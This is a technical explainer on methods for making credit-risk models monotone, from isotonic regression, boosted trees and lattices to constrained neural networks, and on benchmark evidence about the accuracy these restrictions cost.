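The standard algorithm for isotonic regression with one input is pool adjacent violators. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of four groups.

| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed default rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Fitted default rate | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.30 |

The algorithm works from left to right. The rates 0.10 and 0.20 are in order, but 0.15 is lower than 0.20, so it merges those two groups and gives both their average, 0.175. It then checks that 0.175 is not below 0.10 and moves on to 0.30, which needs no change. If the last rate were 0.12, the algorithm would merge it with the previous two groups, and all three would get a rate of about 0.157. The average is weighted by group size, so with three times as many borrowers at two late payments as at one, the merged rate in the table would be 0.1625.

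This takes almost no computing time and doesn't limit the curve in any other way. But it leaves flat stretches, so the lender now treats one and two late payments alike, although the second probably adds some risk.

With several inputs, many pairs of borrowers can't be compared, so the lender has to solve a larger optimisation problem with an inequality for each comparable pair. The fit also becomes too flexible, because a borrower who can't be compared with anyone else gets a fitted probability equal to their own outcome, 0 or 1. Comparable pairs become rare as inputs are added, so isotonic regression works best with one or two inputs.

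### Boosted trees

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are libraries for gradient boosting, which adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so the libraries only need to restrict each tree. The developer supplies a list with one sign for each input. In XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, for example, (1, −1) means that the prediction cannot fall as the first input rises and cannot rise as the second does.

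A tree grows by splitting a group of borrowers in two and giving each part its own prediction. If a split uses a restricted input and the two predictions are in the wrong order, the library rejects it. The library must also account for earlier splits on restricted inputs as the tree grows, a requirement described in the test code of scikit-learn, a Python library with its own boosted trees. Suppose a tree gives a risk score of 5 to people with at most one late payment and 10 to everyone else, then splits the first group by income into scores of 2 and 12. Even if income is unrestricted, the second split breaks the restriction on late payments, because a poor applicant with one late payment would score 12 and the same applicant with two would score 10.

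Scikit-learn prevents this by setting a bound halfway between the two scores, at 7.5. Later scores must stay at or below the bound on the left and at or above it on the right. The pseudocode in *how does xgboost enforce monotonicity constraints*, a programming Q&A page, describes the same approach for LightGBM. Each new split must keep its scores within the bounds it inherits, and the midpoint of those scores becomes a bound for the splits below it.

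The midpoint guarantees monotonicity, but it also rules out many monotone trees. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows this with an example that is easily adapted to credit. A tree first predicts a default risk of 0.3 for people without late payments and 0.6 for people with them. It then splits the people with late payments by income, predicting 0.5 for the richer people and 0.8 for the poorer. Finally, it splits the people without late payments by income. The poorer people in this group have a true risk of 0.7.

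The tree should be able to predict a risk of 0.7 for poorer people without late payments, because poorer people with late payments have a higher risk of 0.8. But the midpoint of the first split caps the prediction at 0.45. Auguste and colleagues propose two looser methods. The faster one caps everyone without late payments at the lowest prediction for people with late payments, so the poorer people in this group get 0.5. The slower one stores separate caps for different parts of this group, so the poorer people get 0.7.

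Later trees can't fully correct this error. Every monotone tree adds at least as much risk for people with late payments as for otherwise identical people without them, so later trees can't narrow the gap between the two. In the example, the midpoint method leaves a gap of 0.35 between the poorer groups when the true gap is 0.1. Boosting reduces this problem by adding only a fraction of each tree's prediction. If the fraction is a tenth, the first tree creates a gap of 0.035, and later trees can widen it to 0.1.

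This may be why the measured gains from looser bounds are small. Auguste and colleagues used 48,842 American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and required the prediction to rise with age, education and weekly hours. Their best method reduced the loss by up to 1 per cent early in training and around 0.1 per cent later. After many rounds it began to overfit, and it scored below the original method on some measures on the test data. The slower method can take twice as long in extreme cases.

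Their best method combines looser bounds with a penalty on restricted splits near the top of a tree. With this penalty, the faster method did almost as well on the census data as the slower one. The penalty helps because tree algorithms choose the split with the largest immediate gain and ignore how much it will limit later splits. An early restricted split limits most of the tree, so its immediate gain is often misleading.

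LightGBM now offers both looser methods and the penalty, but its default is still the midpoint method, even though its documentation warns that this "over-constrains the predictions". A developer who never changes the setting may lose accuracy unnecessarily. XGBoost's faster training modes consider only a limited number of cut-offs for each input, and if the restriction rules them all out, the tree stops growing too early. The documentation suggests allowing more cut-offs.

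CatBoost splits every group at the same level of a tree by the same test. According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), it relies less on local bounds than the other two libraries and instead adjusts the predictions after each round to keep the whole model monotone. CatBoost can impose monotonicity only on numerical inputs, and only when training on a CPU rather than a GPU. LightGBM can't constrain categorical inputs either, so a developer must convert an ordered category, such as level of education, to numbers before constraining it.

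LightGBM has an option to fit a straight line within each final group instead of a single value, which breaks the guarantee because the library doesn't apply the restriction to these lines. If one group contains people with zero to three late payments, its line may slope downwards, so that the predicted risk falls with each additional late payment.

### Additive models and lattices

TensorFlow Lattice, Google's library for shape restrictions, builds each curve of an additive model from straight segments. The developer chooses the points where the segments meet, and the algorithm learns the curve's height at each point, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The curve is monotone everywhere if

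θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θ_K.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog explains that the algorithm alternates between changing the heights to reduce the training loss and moving them to the nearest heights that satisfy the inequalities. If the first step produces 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30, the nearest permitted heights are 0.10, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.30, as in isotonic regression. The library finds the nearest permitted heights by enforcing a few of the inequalities at a time.

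Other shapes need only different inequalities. For diminishing returns, each rise must be smaller than the one before, as in 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35. If the points are unevenly spaced, the developer compares slopes instead. The library also lets developers specify an order among categories, which the tree libraries don't. Monotonicity prevents much overfitting, so developers can use many segments with little risk.

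Restricting one curve can shift a forbidden pattern to another curve. Suppose risk in the data falls between the third and fifth month of delay, and the unpaid balance grows with the delay. If the developer restricts only the curve for delay, training can recreate part of the reversal by lowering the predicted risk for large balances. The developer could restrict the curve for balance as well, or train without restrictions and then apply pool adjacent violators to the curve for delay. Correcting the curve after training prevents the shift, but the corrected curve may no longer fit well with the others.

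Additive models leave out interactions. A lattice includes them by storing a score for each combination of input values and interpolating between these entries. With two inputs that run from 0 to 1, it has four entries:

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)θ₀₀ + (1 − x₁)x₂θ₀₁ + x₁(1 − x₂)θ₁₀ + x₁x₂θ₁₁.

The slope in the first input is

(1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁),

which is a weighted average of two differences. If θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁, the slope is never negative, so two inequalities guarantee monotonicity at every point.

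A lattice can also make one input count for more when another is high. Let x₁ be the share of bills a customer paid on time and x₂ the length of their payment history. A long history should make a perfect record help more and a poor one hurt more. The blog calls this a trust constraint and writes it as θ₁₁ > θ₁₀ > θ₀₀ > θ₀₁. If the entries are 20, 10, 4 and −6, the difference between a perfect and a poor record is 6 points for a short history and 26 for a long one.

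*Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020) adds restrictions that make one input matter more than another. Under monotonic dominance, the score rises with both inputs, and always at least as steeply with the dominant one. For counts of serious and mild delinquencies, this is Chen and Ye's strong pairwise condition, which no useful additive model can satisfy if the dominant curve levels off. Range dominance is weaker, requiring only that moving the dominant input from its minimum to its maximum changes the score at least as much as doing the same with the other input. Both curves may then level off, but a mild delinquency can sometimes raise the predicted risk more than a serious one.

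A lattice can satisfy the strong condition in cases where an additive model can't. In Chen and Ye's example, the default probability is 0.2 for one mild delinquency, 0.3 for one serious delinquency, 0.35 for one of each and 0.4 for two serious ones. A lattice can store all four values, which satisfy the condition because 0.2 is below 0.3 and 0.35 is below 0.4. But the inequalities that Gupta, Louidor and colleagues give for lattices also cover the interpolated points between whole numbers. They require the value for one mild delinquency to be no more than halfway between the values for none and for one of each. If the probability for none is zero, that limit is 0.175, so the inequalities exclude Chen and Ye's values even though delinquency counts are always whole numbers.

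The main problem with lattices is their size. With two values per input, a lattice needs 1,024 entries for ten inputs and about a billion for 30. Developers therefore usually add the outputs of many small lattices. Fifty lattices with four inputs each need only 800 entries in total, but they can represent interactions only between inputs that share a lattice.

### Neural networks with non-negative weights

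A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function. If no weight is negative and no activation function decreases, raising an input can't lower the network's output, so the network is monotone everywhere. Developers usually keep the weights non-negative by squaring them or taking their absolute values.

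Requiring non-negative weights to make a network monotone can severely limit what it can represent. Most modern networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which is convex, meaning its slope never decreases. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that non-negative weights preserve convexity from layer to layer. A ReLU network with these weights can therefore represent a risk that rises faster and faster, but not one that levels off.

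Suppose the default rates for people with zero, one and two late payments are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30. These rates are already monotone, but a convex curve can't pass through them, because its middle value can't exceed the average of the outer two, here 0.175. If the groups are equally large, the convex curve with the smallest squared error is a straight line through 0.075, 0.20 and 0.325, which overestimates the default rate of people with no late payments by 50%. The error comes entirely from the method's restriction to convex curves, since the monotonicity requirement alone would allow an exact fit.

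Older monotone networks avoid this with activations such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. They can represent any monotone pattern but are hard to train, because small changes to the weights have almost no effect where the curve is flat.

Sartor and colleagues prove that networks can avoid both problems by alternating two activations. ReLU is flat for negative values, and its mirror image, min(0, z), is flat for positive ones. Together they can form a step:

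max(0, 1 + min(0, z)).

This function equals 0 up to z = −1, rises to 1 at z = 0 and then stays at 1. With three hidden layers of alternating activations, a network can match any monotone function at any finite set of points, regardless of the number of inputs. Earlier researchers had proved that four layers in total were enough, but only for activations that jump abruptly from 0 to 1, which standard training methods can't handle.

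The same paper shows that ReLU alone is enough if all weights are zero or negative and the network has at least four layers. Each layer then reverses the direction of the effect, and four reversals restore it. These theorems prove that a suitable network exists, but they don't guarantee that training will find it.

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes a network with an adjustable curve on every connection. Each coefficient of a curve is the previous one plus an exponential. Exponentials are always positive, so the curve rises whatever values the algorithm learns, and training needs no correction step. On a loan default data set, the network scored 65.49 per cent, against 65.47 for the best earlier monotone network in the comparison.

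Krasnov and colleagues also tested the monotone network on simulated data generated from monotone functions. With six inputs, its median squared error was 0.05, compared with about 16,000 for an unrestricted network of the same type, which overfitted badly. The restriction can therefore help a lot when the true relationship is monotone, although this unrestricted network was an unusually weak baseline.

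*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) builds a network whose output is the smallest result from several branches. Most branches take the largest of several non-negatively weighted sums and pass it through a monotone network. The maximum and minimum of increasing functions are also increasing, so the whole network is monotone. The paper proves that it can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) extends the monotonicity guarantee to networks that process data over time. In a credit model, this could ensure that a worse payment record in March never lowers the predicted risk in June.

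Lenders often want to restrict only some inputs. In an ordinary network, all inputs share the later layers, so restricting even one input requires non-negative weights there. The Google blog therefore recommends processing the unrestricted inputs in a separate, ordinary network and combining the results in monotone layers at the end.

### Penalties and certificates

Developers can also leave the network's design unchanged and penalise violations during training. *PenDer* (Gupta, Marla and colleagues, 2021) calculates the slope of the output with respect to each restricted input at every training record, and adds the square of any slope with the wrong sign to the training loss. It increases the penalty for records where the violation persists. The same method can enforce diminishing returns by penalising the change in slope.

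PenDer needed at most twice as many training rounds as an ordinary network, and it does not limit the functions the network can represent. But it checks slopes only at the training records, and Sartor and colleagues warn that such penalties often fail for people unlike those in the training data. In Wang and Gupta's Taiwanese data, for example, the unrestricted model went wrong for the few people with long delays, and a violation there would add little to the average penalty.

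To get a guarantee, the developer can have a solver search the trained network for violations, which are pairs of records that differ only in the restricted inputs and whose outputs are in the wrong order. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) formulates this search as a mixed-integer program. Each ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its weighted sum. A variable that must be 0 or 1 represents this choice, and everything else in the network is linear. If the solver proves that no violation exists, the network is monotone over the range searched.

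If the solver finds a violation, the developer can add it to the training data, then retrain and check again. Other researchers have automated this cycle. Checking can take a lot of computing time because a network with 100 ReLU units has up to 2^100 combinations of units being on or off. Solvers can rule out most of them without testing each one, but Sartor and colleagues note that checking can still take prohibitively long.

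### The cost of the method

| Method | Where the guarantee holds | What it can represent | Computing cost | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | Everywhere, with a monotone rule for new records | Any monotone score | Very low for one input | One or two |
| Boosted trees | Everywhere, with constant values in each final group | Most monotone scores, but crude bounds exclude some trees | Low | Many |
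| Additive curves | Everywhere | No interactions | Low | Many |
| Lattices | Everywhere | Any continuous monotone score, with enough entries | At least doubles with each input | Few per lattice |
| Non-negative networks | Everywhere | Only convex scores with ReLU, any monotone score with alternating activations | Moderate | Many |
| Derivative penalties | Nowhere for certain, usually near the training data | Anything an ordinary network can | Up to twice the training rounds | Many |
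| Certified networks | Everywhere in the range searched | Any monotone score, with enough units | Sometimes prohibitive | Limited by network size |

When imposing monotonicity lowers accuracy, part of the loss may come from the method used to impose it. Gupta, Marla and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a lattice and with PenDer on three tasks. They required the predicted chance of admission to law school to rise with the applicant's test score. They also required the predicted price of a used car to fall with mileage, and the predicted chance that a passenger buys an airline extra to fall with its price, both at a slowing rate.

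| Task | Ordinary network | Lattice | PenDer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admission, accuracy | 75.24% | 74.87% | 74.87% |
| Used cars, average error | $1,941 | $2,080 | $1,982 |
| Airline extras, accuracy | 66.55% | 64.28% | 66.39% |

For used cars, the average error rose by $139 with the lattice and by $41 with PenDer. Both models passed every test of the required shape, so most of the lattice's extra error probably doesn't come from the requirement. In the airline data, PenDer lost much less accuracy than the lattice, but the curves for about 2 per cent of passengers still had the wrong shape. The comparison lacks an unrestricted lattice, which might also have been less accurate than the ordinary network. The researchers were also testing their own method against a rival, which they may have tuned less well.

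A developer can more cleanly separate the accuracy lost to the monotonicity requirement from the accuracy lost to the training method by training the same type of model with and without the restriction, and repeating this with several methods. If one monotone model is nearly as accurate as the best unrestricted model, the requirement itself causes little loss, and larger losses with other methods come from those methods. The developer can also generate data from a known monotone function, so that the requirement itself doesn't reduce accuracy. If a restricted model still does worse than an unrestricted one on a very large sample, the method is responsible.

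### Testing a finished model

A validator can test any model for violations without knowing how it works:

1. Take a sample of real records and add invented ones from regions with little data.
2. Copy each record many times, changing only the restricted input, so that the copies cover its whole range.
3. Run the model on the copies and compare neighbouring outputs.
4. Report the share of records whose outputs never move in the forbidden direction, and the size of the largest violation.

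Gupta, Marla and colleagues call the share in the last step the monotonicity score. It was 0.44 for the ordinary law school network, so a higher test score sometimes lowered the predicted chance of admission for more than half of the applicants. A lender can run this test before making any loans.

A model can score 1 and still violate monotonicity. If 40,000 randomly chosen records show no violation, a validator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 13,000 people in the same population would show one on the values tested. The result is little guide to unusual applicants or a future population. The model could also violate monotonicity between the tested values. The validator can rule this out for counts by testing every value, and for ordinary trees by testing one value between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs.

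Some models allow an exact check. The validator can check the inequalities directly for additive curves and lattices, and a solver can search a small network for violations. H2O, another machine-learning library, has a built-in consistency check for its trees, but the check is off by default, according to the documentation page *monotone_constraints*.

The validator should also look for flat curves, since a model that ignores an input always passes a monotonicity check on that input. The law school lattice had a monotonicity score of 1 because the test score had no effect on its predictions, yet it was as accurate as PenDer, which did use the test score. An admissions office that wants to reward high test scores would have to check for this separately.

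Testing the model's inputs one at a time can miss violations in a person's actual record. If a model uses both debt and the ratio of debt to income, an extra thousand euros of debt raises both. The predicted risk may rise with debt when the ratio is fixed, but fall when both rise. The validator should therefore change the original record and recompute every input. Missing values need a separate test because the restriction covers only comparisons between numbers, so an applicant might get a better score by leaving the number of late payments blank.

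Many validators rely on a partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average prediction for all applicants as one input changes. The average can hide violations. Suppose a second late payment raises the predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.20 for tenants, who make up 70 per cent of applicants, but lowers it from 0.20 to 0.10 for homeowners. The average rises from 0.13 to 0.17, so the plot shows no violation, although the model violates the requirement for 30 per cent of applicants. The plots in XGBoost's documentation are even less useful for finding violations, because they hold all other inputs at their averages and so show the curve for a single, possibly unrealistic, applicant.

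If a partial dependence plot falls where it should rise, the model violates the requirement for at least some applicants. A rising plot rules out violations only for an additive score, whose curve has the same shape for everyone. For other models, the validator can plot a separate line for each applicant, which would show the homeowners' falling lines.

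## Measured accuracy costs in credit scoring and other data

In theory, the accuracy a lender loses from a monotonicity restriction can range from none to all that the restricted inputs add to the model. Researchers who measure this loss on real data seldom count mistakes, because the count depends on one threshold and lenders use many. They mostly use three other measures.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two borrowers default, with predicted risks of 0.6 and 0.2, and three repay, with predicted risks of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The defaulter has the higher predicted risk in five of the six defaulter-repayer pairs, so the model's AUC is 0.83. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

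Precision-recall AUC gives the most weight to the people the model ranks as riskiest. At any threshold, recall is the share of all defaulters that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who default. The measure averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking gets a score close to the default rate, which may be only 0.05.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. Lower scores are better. A borrower with a predicted risk of 0.2 adds 0.64 to the sum being averaged by defaulting and 0.04 by repaying. Halving all of a model's predicted risks would change its Brier score but not its AUC. The Brier score therefore matters most to lenders who use the probabilities to set interest rates.

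AUC counts every pair of borrowers, including pairs in which the lender would refuse both. A restriction can therefore lower AUC without changing any lending decision, and a small fall in AUC can accompany a larger loss of accuracy near the lender's threshold.

### Five credit data sets

Koklev defines the "price of monotonicity" as the percentage by which a performance measure worsens when the restriction is added. If AUC falls from 0.800 to 0.792, the price is 1 per cent. This definition makes losses in AUC look small, because even a random ranking scores 0.5. The model's advantage over a random ranking falls from 0.300 to 0.292, a loss of 2.7 per cent.

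The benchmark, from December 2025, covers five public data sets and the boosting libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each pairing of data set and library, Koklev trained one model with monotonicity restrictions and one without. Both had the same training and test records, the same inputs and the same grid of candidate settings, usually 625 combinations. Koklev chose the best settings for each model separately by cross-validation on the training data. To measure uncertainty, Koklev resampled the test set with replacement 1,000 times and compared the two models on each sample.

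| Data set | Training records | Default rate | Restricted inputs | AUC cost | Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 20.0% | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6.7% | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 30.0% | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 22.1% | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 4.7% | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

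The accuracy losses in the table are averages over the three libraries. CatBoost had the smallest average loss in AUC, at 0.6 per cent, against 0.9 per cent for each of the other two, but the loss varied much more between data sets than between libraries. In 10 of the 15 comparisons, the 95 per cent interval for the loss in AUC excluded zero.

On the German data, the restriction's effect ranged from a 1.1 per cent loss of accuracy with XGBoost to a 0.5 per cent gain with CatBoost. The test set has only 300 people, so all three intervals include zero, and the one for XGBoost runs from a 1.0 per cent gain to a 3.2 per cent loss. A lender can't determine from these data whether the restriction leaves accuracy unharmed or reduces it by a fair amount.

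The Polish data are company accounts, which the model uses to predict bankruptcy. AUC fell by 2.0 to 2.9 per cent depending on the library, but precision-recall AUC fell by 14 to 16 per cent. The two measures can differ this much because bankruptcies are rare. The test set contains roughly 150 bankrupt companies and 3,000 healthy ones. Suppose 80 of the 100 companies with the highest predicted risk went bankrupt, and 30 healthy companies then move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Each bankrupt company then ranks below 30 more of the 3,000 healthy ones, which lowers AUC by only 0.01. But an analyst who wants to catch the same 80 bankruptcies must flag 130 companies instead of 100, so precision falls from 80 to 62 per cent.

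The restriction raised the Brier score by 12.9 per cent, which is a small increase in absolute terms. A model that gave every company the average risk of 4.7 per cent would score about 0.045. If the unrestricted models scored below that, the restriction added less than 0.006 to their scores. However, a perfect model would score 0, only 0.045 better than that crude model, so a bank that relies on these probabilities could still find the loss of accuracy serious.

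### Restrictions in the wrong direction

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every restriction reversed, so that, for example, predicted risk could never fall as income rose. On average, AUC worsened by 8.6 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent when the restrictions ran in the correct directions, and the Brier score worsened by 11.0 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent.

| Data set | AUC cost, correct direction | AUC cost, wrong direction | First cost as a share of the second |
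|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% | About 1% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% | About 1% |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.8% | 5.6% | 14% |
| German Credit | 1.1% | 2.5% | 44% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 2.3% | About 3.7% | About 60% |

The large losses show that the restricted inputs matter a great deal on Give Me Some Credit. The correct restrictions barely reduce accuracy there because the data already fit them.

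The last column, which Koklev does not calculate, makes this comparison more precise. Even with the wrong directions, training can make the curves flat, which has the same effect as removing the restricted inputs. The accuracy lost with the wrong directions is therefore a rough minimum for the ablation gap, the accuracy lost by removing those inputs. The accuracy lost with the correct restrictions was about 1 per cent of the ablation gap or less on Give Me Some Credit, but may have been more than half of it on the Polish data.

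The test can confirm the general direction of a relationship but not that it holds everywhere. If risk rises through four months of delay and falls in the fifth, the correct restriction will still easily outperform the reversed one. The Taiwanese data pass the test by a factor of seven, yet the correct restrictions measurably reduce accuracy there.

### What drives the cost

Koklev observes that the restrictions reduce accuracy least on the two largest data sets. The loss on Lending Club is more likely small because risk does move in one direction with each of the three restricted inputs, which include the FICO score. Koklev suggests instead that with plenty of data the restrictions prevent overfitting while introducing little bias, but a model trained on 829,347 loans has little overfitting to prevent.

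The paper also suggests that the cost depends on the number of restricted inputs relative to the number of records. The Polish data have 5.6 restricted inputs per thousand training records, and the Taiwanese data have 0.4. But the German data have 5.7, and their average cost was only 0.3 per cent. The intervals on the German data are wide, so this result doesn't refute the idea, but it leaves little evidence for it. The share of inputs that are restricted doesn't explain the pattern either, since it is similar on Give Me Some Credit (60 per cent) and the Polish data (64 per cent).

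The Polish result may be partly due to financial ratios that reverse their meaning. Debt divided by equity is high for a heavily indebted company but negative for one whose debts exceed its assets. A model that must raise the predicted risk whenever this ratio rises will assign a lower risk to the insolvent company. A developer could avoid this by using another ratio, such as debt divided by assets.

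The five data sets differ in size, type of borrower, default rate and number of restrictions, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations. A cleaner experiment would train on samples of different sizes from one large data set and add the restrictions a few at a time.

The intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of training records, because Koklev split each data set into training and test records only once and redrew only the test records. This could matter a lot for the German data, which has 700 training records. Koklev split only the Lending Club data by date, training on loans from 2007 to 2015 and testing on loans from 2017 and 2018, which is closer to how lenders use their models.

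A lender that imposes a restriction as a norm should be especially careful with these figures, because norms that conflict with the data will usually reduce accuracy more than the restrictions in the benchmark. Koklev chose the directions from economic reasoning and earlier research, checked them against the training data, and left inputs with unclear effects unrestricted. The benchmark therefore mostly measures the loss of accuracy from restrictions that someone already believed to be true. Koklev recommends leaving age unrestricted, for example, because its effect is often U-shaped, whereas the American rule on elderly applicants applies regardless of the data.

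### Law students, borrowers and schools

Wang and Gupta published a smaller set of results in 2020. All the models in the table are additive, so the comparisons isolate the effect of monotonicity in additive models.

| Task and measure | Inputs | Restricted inputs | Without restriction | With restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, accuracy | 2 | 2 | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit default, accuracy | 2 | 1 | 81.55% | 81.60% |
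| Credit default, accuracy | 24 | 6 | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School funding, AUC | 2 | 2 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School funding, AUC | 28 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.746 |

The law school result is weak evidence that requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy only slightly. The gain of 0.08 percentage points amounts to about four of the 5,400 students in the test set. Nearly all the students passed the exam, so any model that predicts a pass for almost everyone looks accurate. An unrestricted neural network scored 94.89 per cent, and unrestricted boosted trees scored 94.80 per cent.

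The school funding data describe 619,327 projects for which American teachers sought donations. The model predicts which projects the website DonorsChoose.org would class as "exciting", and the restriction is that a project's score may never fall because its school is poorer or because it reaches more students. The restriction didn't lower AUC, but there was little accuracy to lose by restricting these two inputs. A model with only those inputs had an AUC of 0.517, hardly better than chance, so nearly all of the larger model's accuracy probably came from its other 26 inputs.

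The credit data, which cover the same 30,000 Taiwanese customers that Koklev used, are more informative. In a model with all 24 inputs, restrictions on the six monthly repayment records lowered accuracy by 1.16 percentage points, which is a substantial loss on these data. A lender that accepted everybody would be right about 78 per cent of the time, because that share of customers did not default. The unrestricted model improved on this by about four points, and the restricted model lost more than a quarter of that improvement.

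Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to the randomness of the sample, because accuracy on the training data fell only from 82.44 to 82.35 per cent. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, since if the restrictions ruled out an important pattern, the restricted model should also have fitted the training data noticeably worse.

An unlucky test set does not convincingly explain the drop either. The test set had 6,000 customers, so the drop corresponds to about 70 extra mistakes. If both models were tested on the same customers, only the customers they classified differently affect the gap. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 70 unless the models disagreed on about 1,300 customers, more than a fifth of the test set. Two additive models with almost the same training accuracy are unlikely to disagree that often. The training runs may have contributed, for example if tuning on the validation data led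 to a poor learning rate for the restricted model.

Koklev's results make it more plausible that the restrictions reduce accuracy. On the Taiwanese data, AUC fell by 0.8 per cent with XGBoost and by 1.2 per cent with each of the other two libraries, and all three intervals exclude zero. These figures are close to Wang and Gupta's drop of 1.16 points only by coincidence, since theirs is a difference in accuracy and Koklev's are relative changes in AUC. The models also differ, because boosted trees include interactions and can lose some of them when a developer restricts the inputs. The restrictions probably reduce accuracy on these data, but by less than Wang and Gupta measured, since so little of their drop appeared in training.

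### Additive models and linear scores

Restricting the form of a model can reduce accuracy more than restricting the direction of its inputs' effects. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), the additive model used in most recent benchmarks, fits one curve per input with small boosted trees. It can also add terms for selected pairs of inputs, which developers can plot as contour maps.

In *BAM*, Koike (2026) switches these pair terms off and on to measure directly how much accuracy is lost by leaving out interactions. The AUC for predicting income from census data was 0.928 without pair terms and 0.929 with them. For predicting diabetes from health survey data, it was 0.829 without them and 0.831 with them. But when the model predicted hourly bicycle rentals, leaving out the pair terms raised the typical error from 49 to 100 bicycles. The hour of the day affects rentals differently on working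 days, when commuters rent bicycles in the morning and evening, than at weekends, and an additive model without pair terms can't represent that difference.

These results don't show how an additive model compares with the best unrestricted one. The broadest source for that comparison is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard with 51 data sets chosen by hand from more than a thousand. The 51 include the German, Taiwanese and Give Me Some Credit data and a version of the Polish bankruptcy data.

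The leaderboard ranks models by Elo rating, a system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to do better on ten data sets for every one on which it does worse. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the ratings as of the end of October 2026.

| Model | Elo rating | Expected wins against LightGBM | How much lower the best model's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
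| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 96% | 4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | – | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 29% | 21% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 8% | 34% |

Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many tables. It predicts outcomes on a new data set from labelled examples, without further training. Each of the other three models in the table is an average of several tuned versions.

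An EBM scores below LightGBM on most data sets, but usually not by much. If the best model on a data set had an AUC of 0.80, the gaps in the last column would put LightGBM at about 0.76, the EBM at 0.75 and the linear model at 0.70. The loss from additivity may be larger than this, because the EBMs on the leaderboard could include pair terms.

Much of LightGBM's advantage also comes from tuning. With default settings, the EBM has a rating of 1,192 and LightGBM 1,184, so a lender that doesn't tune its models does no worse on average with the EBM than with LightGBM. CatBoost's default rating, 1,361, is much higher than either.

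The leaderboard has no traditional scorecards. Logistic regression is the closest substitute, but it probably loses more accuracy than a scorecard would, because a scorecard's bins let it fit curves. The leaderboard also includes 13 data sets on which models predict a quantity, such as a house price, and linear models do especially badly on these. Cheng and colleagues report separate ratings for the two kinds of task from BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that also tests models on later periods and on new groups. Those ratings imply that a linear model would beat LightGBM on about a quarter of the classification data sets, which are the kind of problem lenders mostly face, but on only a tenth of those with a numerical outcome.

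Recent evidence on small trees mostly compares them with other interpretable models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, limiting ordinary trees to six levels of questions. On the 79 classification data sets, the EBM had a slight lead, but no method was reliably second, and results for small trees, logistic regression and most of the other methods largely overlapped. A lender therefore can't tell whether a small tree will do better or worse than a logistic regression without trying both. The study included no unrestricted models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy any of these interpretable methods loses.

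Some methods combine the simple forms. Penalised logistic tree regression, for example, uses the answers to yes-or-no questions from very small trees as inputs to a logistic regression. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) selects it and the EBM as the two most promising recent interpretable models for lenders.

Credit models often need to be both additive and monotone. Chen and Ye found that monotone neural additive models, which fit each curve with a small neural network, were about as accurate on credit data as an ordinary, fully connected network. The monotone additive model also did as well as the unrestricted network and trees on the law school data. Neither comparison includes the foundation models that now lead the rankings.

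### Is there a general trade-off?

*Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data. It rejects, as a general rule, the assumption many developers make that they must give up accuracy to get a model people can understand. In *Challenging the Performance-interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

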